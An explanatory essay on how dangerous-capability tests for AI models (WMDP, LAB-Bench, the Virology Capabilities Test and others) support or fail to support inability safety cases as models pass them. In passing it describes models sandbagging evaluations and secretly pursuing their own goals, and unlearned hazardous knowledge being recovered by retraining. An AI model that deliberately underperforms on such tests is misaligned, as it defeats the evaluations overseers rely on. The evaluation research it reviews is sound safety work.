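# Replacing dangerous-capability tests as AI models pass them, and what failing the harder tests still shows

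## What failing an easier test can show

AI developers and government institutes use dangerous-capability tests to find out whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as carrying out a biological attack or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. They can't test for this directly, because that would mean, for example, making a biological weapon with the model's help. Instead, they give the model a safer and easier task and reason from the result.

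At first, models usually failed tests that were easier than the dangerous tasks themselves. It therefore seemed that they could hardly manage those tasks, and developers released them partly for that reason. Leading models now pass many of the early tests, and testers have moved on to more difficult ones. Whether failing a difficult test is as reassuring as failing an easy one depends on how the original reasoning worked.

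### The inability argument

Engineers in other industries already have a form for this kind of reasoning, called a safety case. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines it, following a Ministry of Defence standard, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The system is presumed unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which people began to doubt that fixed design rules made companies think hard about their own risks. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe in them, and that critics say they create false assurance. Safety cases are nonetheless prominent in the safety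 policies of leading AI developers, as Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, arguing that AI researchers still have things to learn from older safety engineering.

The simplest claim a safety case for an AI model can make is that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument: the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if it had no safeguards and anyone could download it. The paper's other arguments rely on safeguards, the model's good behaviour or the word of trusted AI advisers. Developers relied on inability long before anyone formalised the argument. AISI's November 2024 post, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, describes it as the implicit argument behind every use of capability tests to show that a system is safe.

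The threat task is the harmful undertaking itself, and the proxy task is the safe task that the model faces in the test. In Clymer and colleagues' approach, a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker, designs the proxy tasks so that a model unable to do them is also unable to carry out the threat task. Their examples are quite modest. For a terrorist who wants instructions from a chatbot, the proxy is to score above 50% on a set of questions related to bioweapon development. For a model that would survive on the internet by earning its own money, the proxy is to use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

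A proxy task is a precursor if anything able to do the threat task can also do the proxy. A model that fails a precursor therefore cannot do the threat task. For example, anyone able to swim the English Channel can swim a length of a pool, so someone who can't swim a length can't swim the Channel.

Passing an easier test does not show that a model can do the harder task, even though failing it shows that the model cannot. A model that answers the questions or opens the account may be unable to do the rest, just as most people who can swim a length of a pool could not swim the Channel.

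Safety cases built on tests often also rely on an assumption described in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before a model gains the capability itself. If that is true, a developer who keeps testing for the precursors gets a warning.

### A template for hacking

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the inability argument for hacking claim by claim. It starts from the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks that claim down until a test result could support each piece.

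They begin with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, an AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI model counts as helping if the non-expert using it performs as well as someone from a higher tier of skill, such as a cybersecurity apprentice. They argue that the developer should cover at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't enable the most basic attacks is unlikely to be a concern under the others.

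The next step is to set up the proxies, which are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding weaknesses and the other on exploiting them. In each challenge, the solver uses hacking skill to look for a string of characters hidden in a prepared system, and either finds it or does not, so a computer can do the marking. Each set has a pass mark, and to place it the testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices would score with only an internet search to help them. Then the testers run the evaluation, which might involve the AI model working alone, the model with a human overseer, or people working with the model. If the score stays below the mark, the developer concludes that this risk model is of no concern.

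That conclusion depends on a side-claim, an assumption that supports the step from one claim to the next. Here, the assumption is that the proxies and their pass marks are adequate. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy more loosely than Clymer and colleagues do, as a task that testers can feasibly run and on which performance correlates with the real capability. Correlation alone would not justify the conclusion, because a model could fail the proxy and still have the capability, just as some very good basketball players are short even though height correlates with skill at the game. The side-claim therefore has to add that failure on either set of challenges implies that the risk model is of no concern.

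A developer might defend this on two grounds. The challenges might require steps similar to those of the real attack, or they might predict success at it for some other reason. Experts can give an opinion on both points, and experimenters can measure how people of each tier score, although study volunteers don't have an attacker's motives or practical constraints. Using the word "either" also assumes that a model that cannot find weaknesses is harmless, which is true only if the attacker has no other way to learn about them. An attacker who learns about them from somebody else needs the model only for the rest of the attack.

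Goemans and colleagues also list ways the case could fail, which they call defeaters. A developer keen to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. Scores on separate tasks may not capture what a model can do by combining skills. The testers may also be poor at elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training and a computing budget to bring out a model's full ability. Attackers could then get more out of the model than the testers did. And a model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, though Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it. To guard against weak elicitation, they suggest setting a conservative pass mark, so that a model that performs somewhat better in the real world than in testing would still not be dangerous.

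In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) focus on models that secretly pursue their own goals, but they list similar assumptions for drawing conclusions from a failed test. The testers must have thought of every relevant capability, included a task for each (or have good reason to think their existing tasks predict results on the missing ones), made the tasks realistic, and elicited performance close to the model's best. Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for identifying every relevant capability.

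Doubts of this kind add up quickly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) considered a small, seven-component fragment of the Goemans template. They calculated that to be 95% confident in the whole fragment, one must be about 99.3% confident in each component, assuming that the components are independent and all have to hold. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. They suspect that 99.3% would be very hard to reach, at least for a component that is a judgement about the future, though they allow that several separate arguments for the same claim might help.

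### What a pass and a fail are worth

The premise is never certain, so it helps to put a number on the doubt. The miss rate is the chance that a model able to do the threat task fails the proxy, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly or because it would do the real task in a different way. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a model unable to do the threat task passes the proxy anyway. A perfect precursor has a miss rate of zero but can have any false-alarm rate.

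Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these two rates with the prior, which is the probability that the model was able to do the threat task as judged before the test:

P(able, given a fail) = (prior × miss rate) ÷ [(prior × miss rate) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

P(able, given a pass) = (prior × (1 − miss rate)) ÷ [(prior × (1 − miss rate)) + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

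In an invented example, experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model could do the threat task, and the proxy has a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 can do the threat task, and 198 of those pass the proxy while 2 fail. Of the 800 that can't, 160 pass and 640 fail. A fail therefore lowers the chance that a model can do the task from 20% to 0.3% (2 of 642 failures). A pass raises it to 55% (198 of 358 passes), which is a reason to worry but far from proof.

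Suppose models then get better at whatever the proxy measures, while the share that can do the threat task stays at 20%. The false-alarm rate rises to 95%.

| False-alarm rate | Able models among those that pass | Chance of being able after a pass | Able models among those that fail | Chance of being able after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 198 of 358 | 55% | 2 of 642 | 0.3% |
| 95% | 198 of 958 | 21% | 2 of 42 | 4.8% |

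A pass now moves the estimate only from 20% to 21%, so testers learn almost nothing from it. This happens when a test is saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Failing the same test would still be informative, lowering the estimate to about 5%, but only 42 models in 1,000 would fail.

How much a fail lowers the estimated chance of danger depends mostly on the miss rate. With the false-alarm rate back at 20%, if the miss rate were 10% instead of 1%, a fail would leave a 3% chance of danger, about ten times the chance with a 1% miss rate. The result also depends on the prior. With the original rates, experts who started at 50% would end at 1.2% after a fail. In practice, all of these inputs are judgements. To measure a miss rate directly, testers would need models already known to be able to do the threat task.

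Clymer and colleagues write that developers can easily show that a model has a dangerous capability by having it perform an array of proxy tasks, which seems to conflict with the claim that a pass proves nothing. I think they would be wrong about a single easy proxy, but an array can provide much stronger evidence than any one of its tasks. If two proxies each have the rates in the first example, and a model's errors on one are independent of its errors on the other, only 4% of unable models pass both, and a model that passes both has an 86% chance of being able to do the threat task. But the second pass adds very little evidence if the two proxies test much the same knowledge.

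Ruling out a capability means showing that the model lacks it, which requires a test with a low miss rate. Ruling one in means showing that the model has it, which requires a low false-alarm rate. Easy tests tend to be good for ruling out and poor for ruling in, so they work well for a developer as long as its models keep failing them.

### From one test to a ladder

When a model passes an easy proxy, its developer loses its evidence that the model is safe, although the pass does not show that the model is dangerous. The obvious next step is to try a harder proxy for the same threat task. If the model fails that one, the developer can make the inability argument again. A series of increasingly difficult proxies for one threat task is a ladder, and each proxy is a rung. In biology, the ladder starts with questions about hazardous facts and goes on to troubleshooting, multi-step tasks and trials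 with people. In hacking, it runs from single puzzles to simulated networks.

Clymer and colleagues had already suggested something like this. They recommend testing a model on the components of a dangerous task and on easier versions of it, to see how far the model is from being able to do the task itself. In their illustration, a series of tasks leads up to an autonomous cyberattack in the wild. If a model can get only as far as the second task, the difference in difficulty between that task and the attack is its "margin of safety".

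The margin is useful because models improve after release, as people find better prompts and build better software around them (called scaffolding). GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, was so weak that such improvements were unlikely to make it capable of causing a catastrophe. With a model closer to that capability, a developer has to allow for them. One sketch of a safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, and the developer has to write a new case once that buffer is used up.

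A proxy also has a margin, which is how much easier it is than the threat task. Each replacement test is harder, so its margin is smaller, and we may no longer be confident that its miss rate is low.

The people who set out the inability argument in 2024 did not expect it to last. Clymer and colleagues rated its "scalability" as weak because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the capabilities the tests look for. Buhl and colleagues thought the first safety cases for AI would rest on inability, but that it was unlikely to be their main focus in the long run, because models would eventually cross the thresholds if progress continued. Balesni and colleagues expected the argument to become harder to make as models took on more complex tasks and became capable of sandbagging. By February 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues had said in *How can safety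 cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They listed how far anyone can rely on capability tests as one of the open questions.

In its post on the template, AISI was more specific, writing that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the pass mark, well before any model crosses it. If the test slightly misrepresents the real capability, or the mark is a little too high, the error hardly matters for a model far below the mark but could make a dangerous model close to it look safe. AISI expected developers of more capable systems to need further arguments, such as ones about safeguards against misuse, but did not think these would entirely replace arguments from inability. A developer who relies on such safeguards must still argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

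## Questions about hazardous facts

The most basic dangerous-capability test is an exam. Testers ask a model questions about biology, chemistry or computer security that would matter to an attacker, and count the right answers. A computer can mark the exam, and anyone can give the same one to every new model.

### The WMDP benchmark

One widely used benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The first release had 4,157 questions with four possible answers each. Of these, 1,520 were on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They started with threat models, which describe how an AI model might help at each stage of an attack, and wrote questions that an attacker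 might face along the way. Nearly two-thirds of the cybersecurity questions are about finding weaknesses and preparing to exploit them, which Li and colleagues say is often the hardest part of an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

A harmless question in the same format would be "Which part of a cell releases most of its energy, the nucleus, the ribosome, the mitochondrion or the membrane?" WMDP's questions are harder and cover knowledge that falls between general knowledge and real hazards, such as expert-level virology. Li and colleagues wanted models to keep general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do or that ransomware is a type of malware. The real hazards, which WMDP leaves out, include a recipe for smallpox and the means to attack a power grid.

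A public test that asked for a dangerous recipe could reveal it to anyone who read the questions. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous information, is closely related to it or forms part of it. They removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive, had two more specialists check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on US export controls.

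Nobody can build a cyberweapon without understanding its parts, so a model that knows nothing about them lacks knowledge it would need to build one. Failing questions about a neighbouring topic is weaker evidence that a model can't build one, because the failure may just reflect a gap in its knowledge.

Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions fairly represent the 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. They gave the removed questions to two open models as a private exam, and both scored about the same as on the public questions, which is some evidence that WMDP measures hazardous knowledge. The result can't show whether a high scorer could make anything, because the private questions were multiple choice too.

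They also built WMDP for research on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. Users who get past a model's refusals can still obtain dangerous information from it, unless that information has been removed. Their method retrains a model so that its internal activity on hazardous text resembles that of a model with little knowledge of the subject, while its activity on ordinary text stays much the same. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, barely changed. But its score on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 52% to 23%, so the method also removed a lot of harmless knowledge about viruses.

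### LAB-Bench

The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, a benchmark about everyday laboratory work, in 2024. FutureHouse designed it to measure how useful a model would be to biologists, not how dangerous, but AI developers adopted several of its question sets as safety tests. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark's successor, describes these question sets.

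In ProtocolQA, the model has to troubleshoot a protocol (the written procedure for an experiment) with an error planted in it. The successor uses the same approach, and the error might be a changed incubation temperature. SeqQA tests reading and manipulating biological sequences. A harmless example would be working out what share of the letters in a stretch of DNA are G or C. Each CloningScenarios question covers one narrow aspect of a situation from a real project in molecular cloning, where biologists insert a piece of DNA into a carrier so that cells will copy it. All of these were multiple choice in the original LAB-Bench.

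### How quickly models passed

In June 2025, Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers' biology tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Automatically marked exams made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Drawing partly on data Lennart Justen published that year, Ho and Berg plotted scores on eleven exams over time. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts. Two years later, they clearly outscored the experts on most of the exams and were approaching full marks. Developers most often used WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, and only the virology test still left much room for higher scores.

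WMDP's biology questions never had much room. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 82% on them in the paper that introduced them.

| Model | Source of score | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Li and colleagues, 2024 | 65.5% | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | Li and colleagues, 2024 | 29.3% | 40.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Li and colleagues, 2024 | 81.6% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
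| Code World Model (Meta) | Meta, 2026 | 78.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | Meta, 2026 | 83.2% | 65.9% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Meta, 2026 | 86.3% | 73.3% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Meta, 2026 | 86.4% | 76.5% | – |

Li and colleagues did not try to remove Zephyr's chemistry knowledge, so its chemistry score hardly changed. The 2026 figures come from Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, which compares a coding model with three other models that anyone can download. Meta used a later version of WMDP with 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with GPT-4's. Each biology score is uncertain by about two percentage points either way, far more than the gap between the top two models. The models have more room to improve on the chemistry questions.

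An average can also hide progress on the questions that matter most. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. (Dual-use knowledge can serve good or harmful ends.) They found that many tasks no longer distinguished new models from old ones, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

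### Why a pass says little

Much of what WMDP covers is public. Li and colleagues chose topics they thought would add little risk if published, and they say that a low-skilled person could readily find online most of the material on building a biological agent. A model that has learned this material may save an attacker little more than a search. Ho and Berg make a similar complaint about ProtocolQA. An attacker can usually look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what a model shows by spotting an artificial error in it.

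Li and colleagues anticipated a broader objection, that the main obstacles for attackers are materials and equipment. They replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. This is a good reason to test models' knowledge, but it doesn't show that knowledge alone is enough to carry out an attack.

The format inflates scores as well. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score on questions with four options is:

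score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

A model could therefore match GPT-4's 51.8% in cybersecurity by knowing about 36% of the answers and guessing the rest. Clymer and colleagues' illustrative pass mark for a bioweapons exam was 50%, which a model could reach on an exam like this by knowing only a third of the answers. A model that can rule out an option or two would score higher. Laurent and colleagues compared LAB-Bench with its successor, which asks for open answers and often makes models work from files or find their own sources. Scores on the successor were 26 to 46 percentage points lower. The change of format does not account for the whole drop, since many of the questions are new and some are longer and more complex.

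Models may also have already seen the answers. Li and colleagues took many of their biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in models' training data. They acknowledge that a model may do as well by memorising a fact as by understanding it.

Even a model that understands the facts may not be able to use them. On ChemBench, a chemistry exam from 2024, models beat human chemists in every topic area but could not reliably apply chemical reasoning, according to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*. Likewise, a person who learned virology from textbooks might pass WMDP without ever having worked in a lab. Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI, reports that novices using AI models beat trained experts on several biology benchmarks.

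### Why a fail can mislead

A model that refuses to answer a question gets no marks for it, even if it could answer correctly, so researchers test refusal separately. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, built *BioTIER*, a set of 542 prompts, to test whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and still answer harmless ones. A model with a perfect score could still have all the knowledge an attacker needs.

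Refusals seem to be a small problem on WMDP. In Meta's comparison, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none. Li and colleagues avoided refusals by taking the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, instead of asking it to write one. This method works only for testers who can see those probabilities.

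Low scores are harder to interpret after unlearning. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out the right answers from their unlearned models' internal activity, and it did only slightly better than guessing, so the knowledge seemed to be gone. But when they trained another unlearned model further on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. A low score after unlearning may therefore be reassuring if the developer keeps control of the model, but not if anyone can download and retrain it.

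WMDP is also usually run without a search tool, but an attacker's model may have one and could use it to look up published facts it doesn't know. This raises the miss rate, and it matters more as models get better at searching.

Ho and Berg nevertheless think that a low score on these exams is a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, while a high one is "highly ambiguous". Li and colleagues similarly wrote in 2024 that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon, but one with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary steps. I think they're right about a model that answers freely, has its original knowledge and has no internet access, but few models that people use meet all three conditions.

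### What the exams are still good for

Ho and Berg concluded that developers' tests as a whole did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that the possibility remained plausible. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. They were frustrated by how little developers disclosed about their other tests. In one Anthropic trial, for example, the threshold for significant additional risk seemed to be five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. They found no published biology results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

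Public exams at least let outsiders compare different companies' models. Meta used WMDP to make such a comparison for Code World Model. The model scored 78% in biology, which is too high for Meta to argue that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, but Meta could point out that it did no better than similarly capable models that people can already download. The argument that a release adds little danger gets easier to make as other companies' models improve, so it offers limited reassurance.

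The original argument applies better to a small model that scores close to 25%, provided that it isn't refusing and nobody has hidden its knowledge by unlearning. For other models, a high score can trigger more expensive tests. Li and colleagues suggested that a model above some threshold might go on to human red-teaming with biosecurity experts.

The exams also remain useful in unlearning research, where the change in a model's score matters more than the score itself. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses WMDP to compare ways of removing knowledge from two small models, including Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues also used in 2024. A method has failed if the score doesn't fall, and even if it does, researchers still have to check whether further training raises it again.

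### Is DualChem a new rung?

In October 2026, Scale AI and the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got about 50% right, while the best got about 67%.

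Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model, meaning how much better a person does with its help. A score for the model's own answers doesn't measure that. Testers would have to compare people who have the model with people who don't. DualChem also looks at how models handle risk, which concerns their safeguards rather than their ability, and finds that they usually answer even when they recognise that a question could be dual-use.

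So DualChem looks like the same kind of test with harder questions. It does fix one weakness of WMDP, because Scale has kept the questions private and models should not have seen them in training. Scores also have room to rise. But a model that passes may still be unable to help anyone make anything. FedScoop also gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to judge whether 67% is good.

The figure may not stay at 67% for long. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced MedChemBench, a test of drug-discovery problems unrelated to weapons. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5%.

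## Tests of troubleshooting and unwritten know-how

The main complaint about the exams is that a person can know the facts and still fail in the lab, and harder factual questions don't address it. Experiments go wrong for reasons that textbooks don't cover, and a beginner working alone may have no idea what to change. People who doubt that amateurs could make a weapon from published instructions often point to this missing know-how, which researchers call tacit knowledge. Testers therefore began to write questions about failed experiments and the tricks that practitioners learn on the job. A model that couldn't answer them would presumably be of little use to an amateur whose experiment had failed.

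### What people know but don't write down

A baker may know that her oven runs cool at the back. She has never written this down, but she could tell an apprentice in one sentence. She also knows by touch when she has kneaded the dough enough, which she can't teach in words. Both are tacit knowledge, but a chatbot could pass on only the fact about the oven.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), describes three kinds of tacit knowledge by their usual names. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could put into words, or has put into words somewhere hard to find. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group of people who have learned to work together.

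Bodily skill is hard to pass on, partly because people don't always know they have it. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that a scientist may do something in a particular way without noticing, even though the experiment depends on it. A colleague can pick up the habit only by working alongside the scientist for a long time, possibly without either of them realising. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that delicate laboratory procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people get from hands-on mentorship and not from reading.

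A language model may have learned some weak tacit knowledge from manuals, forum posts and old papers, or it may be able to work out an answer from related facts. Written tests can check for either ability, but not for the manual skill of the person using the model.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The main test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, released in April 2025. According to a commentary published that week, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), they developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists. Many of the questions come from niche practical problems the virologists met in their own experiments, and many include an image. The writers tried to choose problems that a web search would not easily solve, and virologists reviewed the questions.

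SecureBio says the test covers practical dual-use methods, such as isolating viruses and growing tissue. It leaves out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. A harmless question in the same style might show a photograph of a sunken cake, describe how the cook made it, and ask which of several statements about the failure are true.

To get the mark, a model has to select every true statement and no false ones, which makes guessing much less profitable than on WMDP. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a question has five statements, and that someone judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others:

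chance of getting the question right = p × p × p × p × p = p⁵

Someone who tosses a coin for each statement gets only 3% of such questions right. Someone who judges 74% of the statements correctly gets 22%, and at 90% they get 59%. A modest improvement in judgement can therefore raise the score a lot, and a low score doesn't mean that someone knows very little.

This affects how to read the human results, which look surprisingly low. Virologists answered questions in their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed, and averaged 22.1% even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44% on the same test, and AI Frontiers reported that it did better than 95% of the experts. GPT-4o, released about a year earlier, did better than 53% of them.

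Leading models had outscored the typical expert before VCT came out, so nobody could ever have used it to argue that those models knew less about troubleshooting than a virologist does. By contrast, some models did badly on WMDP when it came out.

Scores have kept rising since then, though not very quickly:

| Who took the test | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 2025 | 22.1% |
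| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | about 44% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026 | about 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | about 61% |

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who took the test, and the second from any company, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the most recent result. SecureBio also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a revised version, VCT-v2, which makes it harder to find the right answers by shortcuts. The model got about 61% on that too, so those shortcuts probably don't account for its high score.

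SecureBio left out the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to answer. That makes sense for measuring ability, but it can distort the score of a model that refuses often. On a related SecureBio test, which covers human pathogens of especially high concern, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test, and the few remaining questions may have been easier.

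### Questions without options

A model taking VCT only has to recognise a true statement, not think of it, which is a weakness of any multiple-choice exam. OpenAI avoided this by rewriting 108 of FutureHouse's multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions to require written answers. The model reads what happened when someone followed a faulty protocol and has to explain in its own words how to fix it. The protocols are common published ones, and the errors in them are glaring.

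The multiple-choice options seem to have helped models a great deal. According to AI Frontiers, o3 got 78% on the original ProtocolQA, almost level with the experts' 79%. GPT-5.5, a newer and stronger model, got only 37% on the open-ended version.

OpenAI also built its own test, TroubleshootingBench, from protocols that models can't have read. PhD scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves, and if a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They then introduced a realistic mistake, such as poor technique in breaking up a sample, and described the failed result. After other experts reviewed the material, the test had 52 protocols with three questions each.

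OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results on these tests for three related models. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology. GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computing to answer.

| Test | Type of answer | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short answer | 37.3% | 36.4% | 36.7% |
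| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 44.1% | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| Private virology questions from SecureBio | Select all that apply | 53.7% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| Private questions by OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | Multiple choice | 78.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% |

All three models did better on private procedures than on published ones, so memorised protocols can't explain their scores on TroubleshootingBench. The comparison is otherwise hard to interpret, because the two tests differ in the kind of mistake as well as the source of the protocol. OpenAI gives no human scores alongside these results, so the card doesn't show whether 53% is better than a working scientist would do.

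GPT-Rosalind-5.5's extra biology training made almost no difference on ProtocolQA, where its score is within one question of GPT-5.5's, but added nine percentage points on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI says it didn't specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats. If the gain is real, training meant to help ordinary biologists also raises scores on a test of dangerous capability, which is a problem for a company that wants to sell that help without increasing the danger.

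The most surprising results are on questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The questions cover every stage of creating a biological threat and focus on points where a lack of tacit knowledge would hold someone up. The writers intended some answers to be available only to people who could track down the relevant papers' authors or who knew others in the field. For other questions, they thought only someone who had tried the protocol would know the answer. OpenAI has never published the questions, yet the models got about 80% right when OpenAI used the consensus of 32 attempts at each question.

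The models may have used other knowledge to infer answers that experts had never published, the wrong options may have been too easy to eliminate, or the knowledge may have been less private than the question writers believed. Any of these would mean that the questions offer less protection than their writers hoped.

World Class Bio, another SecureBio test, has 96 questions about matters that only a handful of specialists know, rather than everyday mishaps. Examples include how to design an unusual experiment and how far a finding in one species applies to another. The model writes its own answers, and SecureBio marks each one against a list of what the answer must and must not include.

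GPT-5.5 got 53% on this test in April 2026. About three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol got 68%, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says it outscored every human expert on this test and SecureBio's other knowledge tests. The human comparison is fairly weak, since experts often answered only some of the questions, and the one expert who beat GPT-5.5 had answered two. GPT-6.2 Astra then did worse than GPT-6 Astra on World Class Bio but slightly better on VCT. SecureBio concluded that the new model's changes were mixed, with no distinct jump in biological capability.

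An amateur would probably get stuck long before needing knowledge this rare. World Class Bio is more relevant to trained scientists who want to try something new.

### Can the user act on the answer?

A more basic problem with all of these tests is that an expert has to put tacit knowledge into words to write a question about it, and whatever can be put into words is no longer tacit. A high score shows that a model can produce the words, but someone still has to turn them into a working experiment.

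The expert who writes a VCT question does some of the user's work. The expert states that the experiment has failed and supplies the relevant details, often with a suitable picture. A real beginner has to notice the failure, photograph the right thing and describe what they did, including mistakes they don't know they made. If a cook's cake sank because he stirred the air out of the egg whites, a model might correctly tell him to fold them in more gently, but he may well think he already did.

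Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, makes a broader version of this argument. She thinks analysts have defined tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that better tools can turn into text. In her view, even perfect instructions don't give the user manual skill, and a beginner can't tell when instructions are wrong. Users also have to adapt instructions to each laboratory, because the water, equipment and chemicals differ.

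Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after a team from Russia came to work beside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site.

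This is good evidence that documents alone were not enough, even for state-backed professionals, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots. A user can show a model a picture of what went wrong and ask what to try next, which the staff at Stepnogorsk couldn't do with a document. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, and a model that answers questions about a particular failure could plausibly erode more. But a model can't work alongside someone in the lab and notice a bad habit, which is what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks matters most.

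Jia and colleagues object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They rank laboratory skills by how long a novice takes to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices but say the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills.

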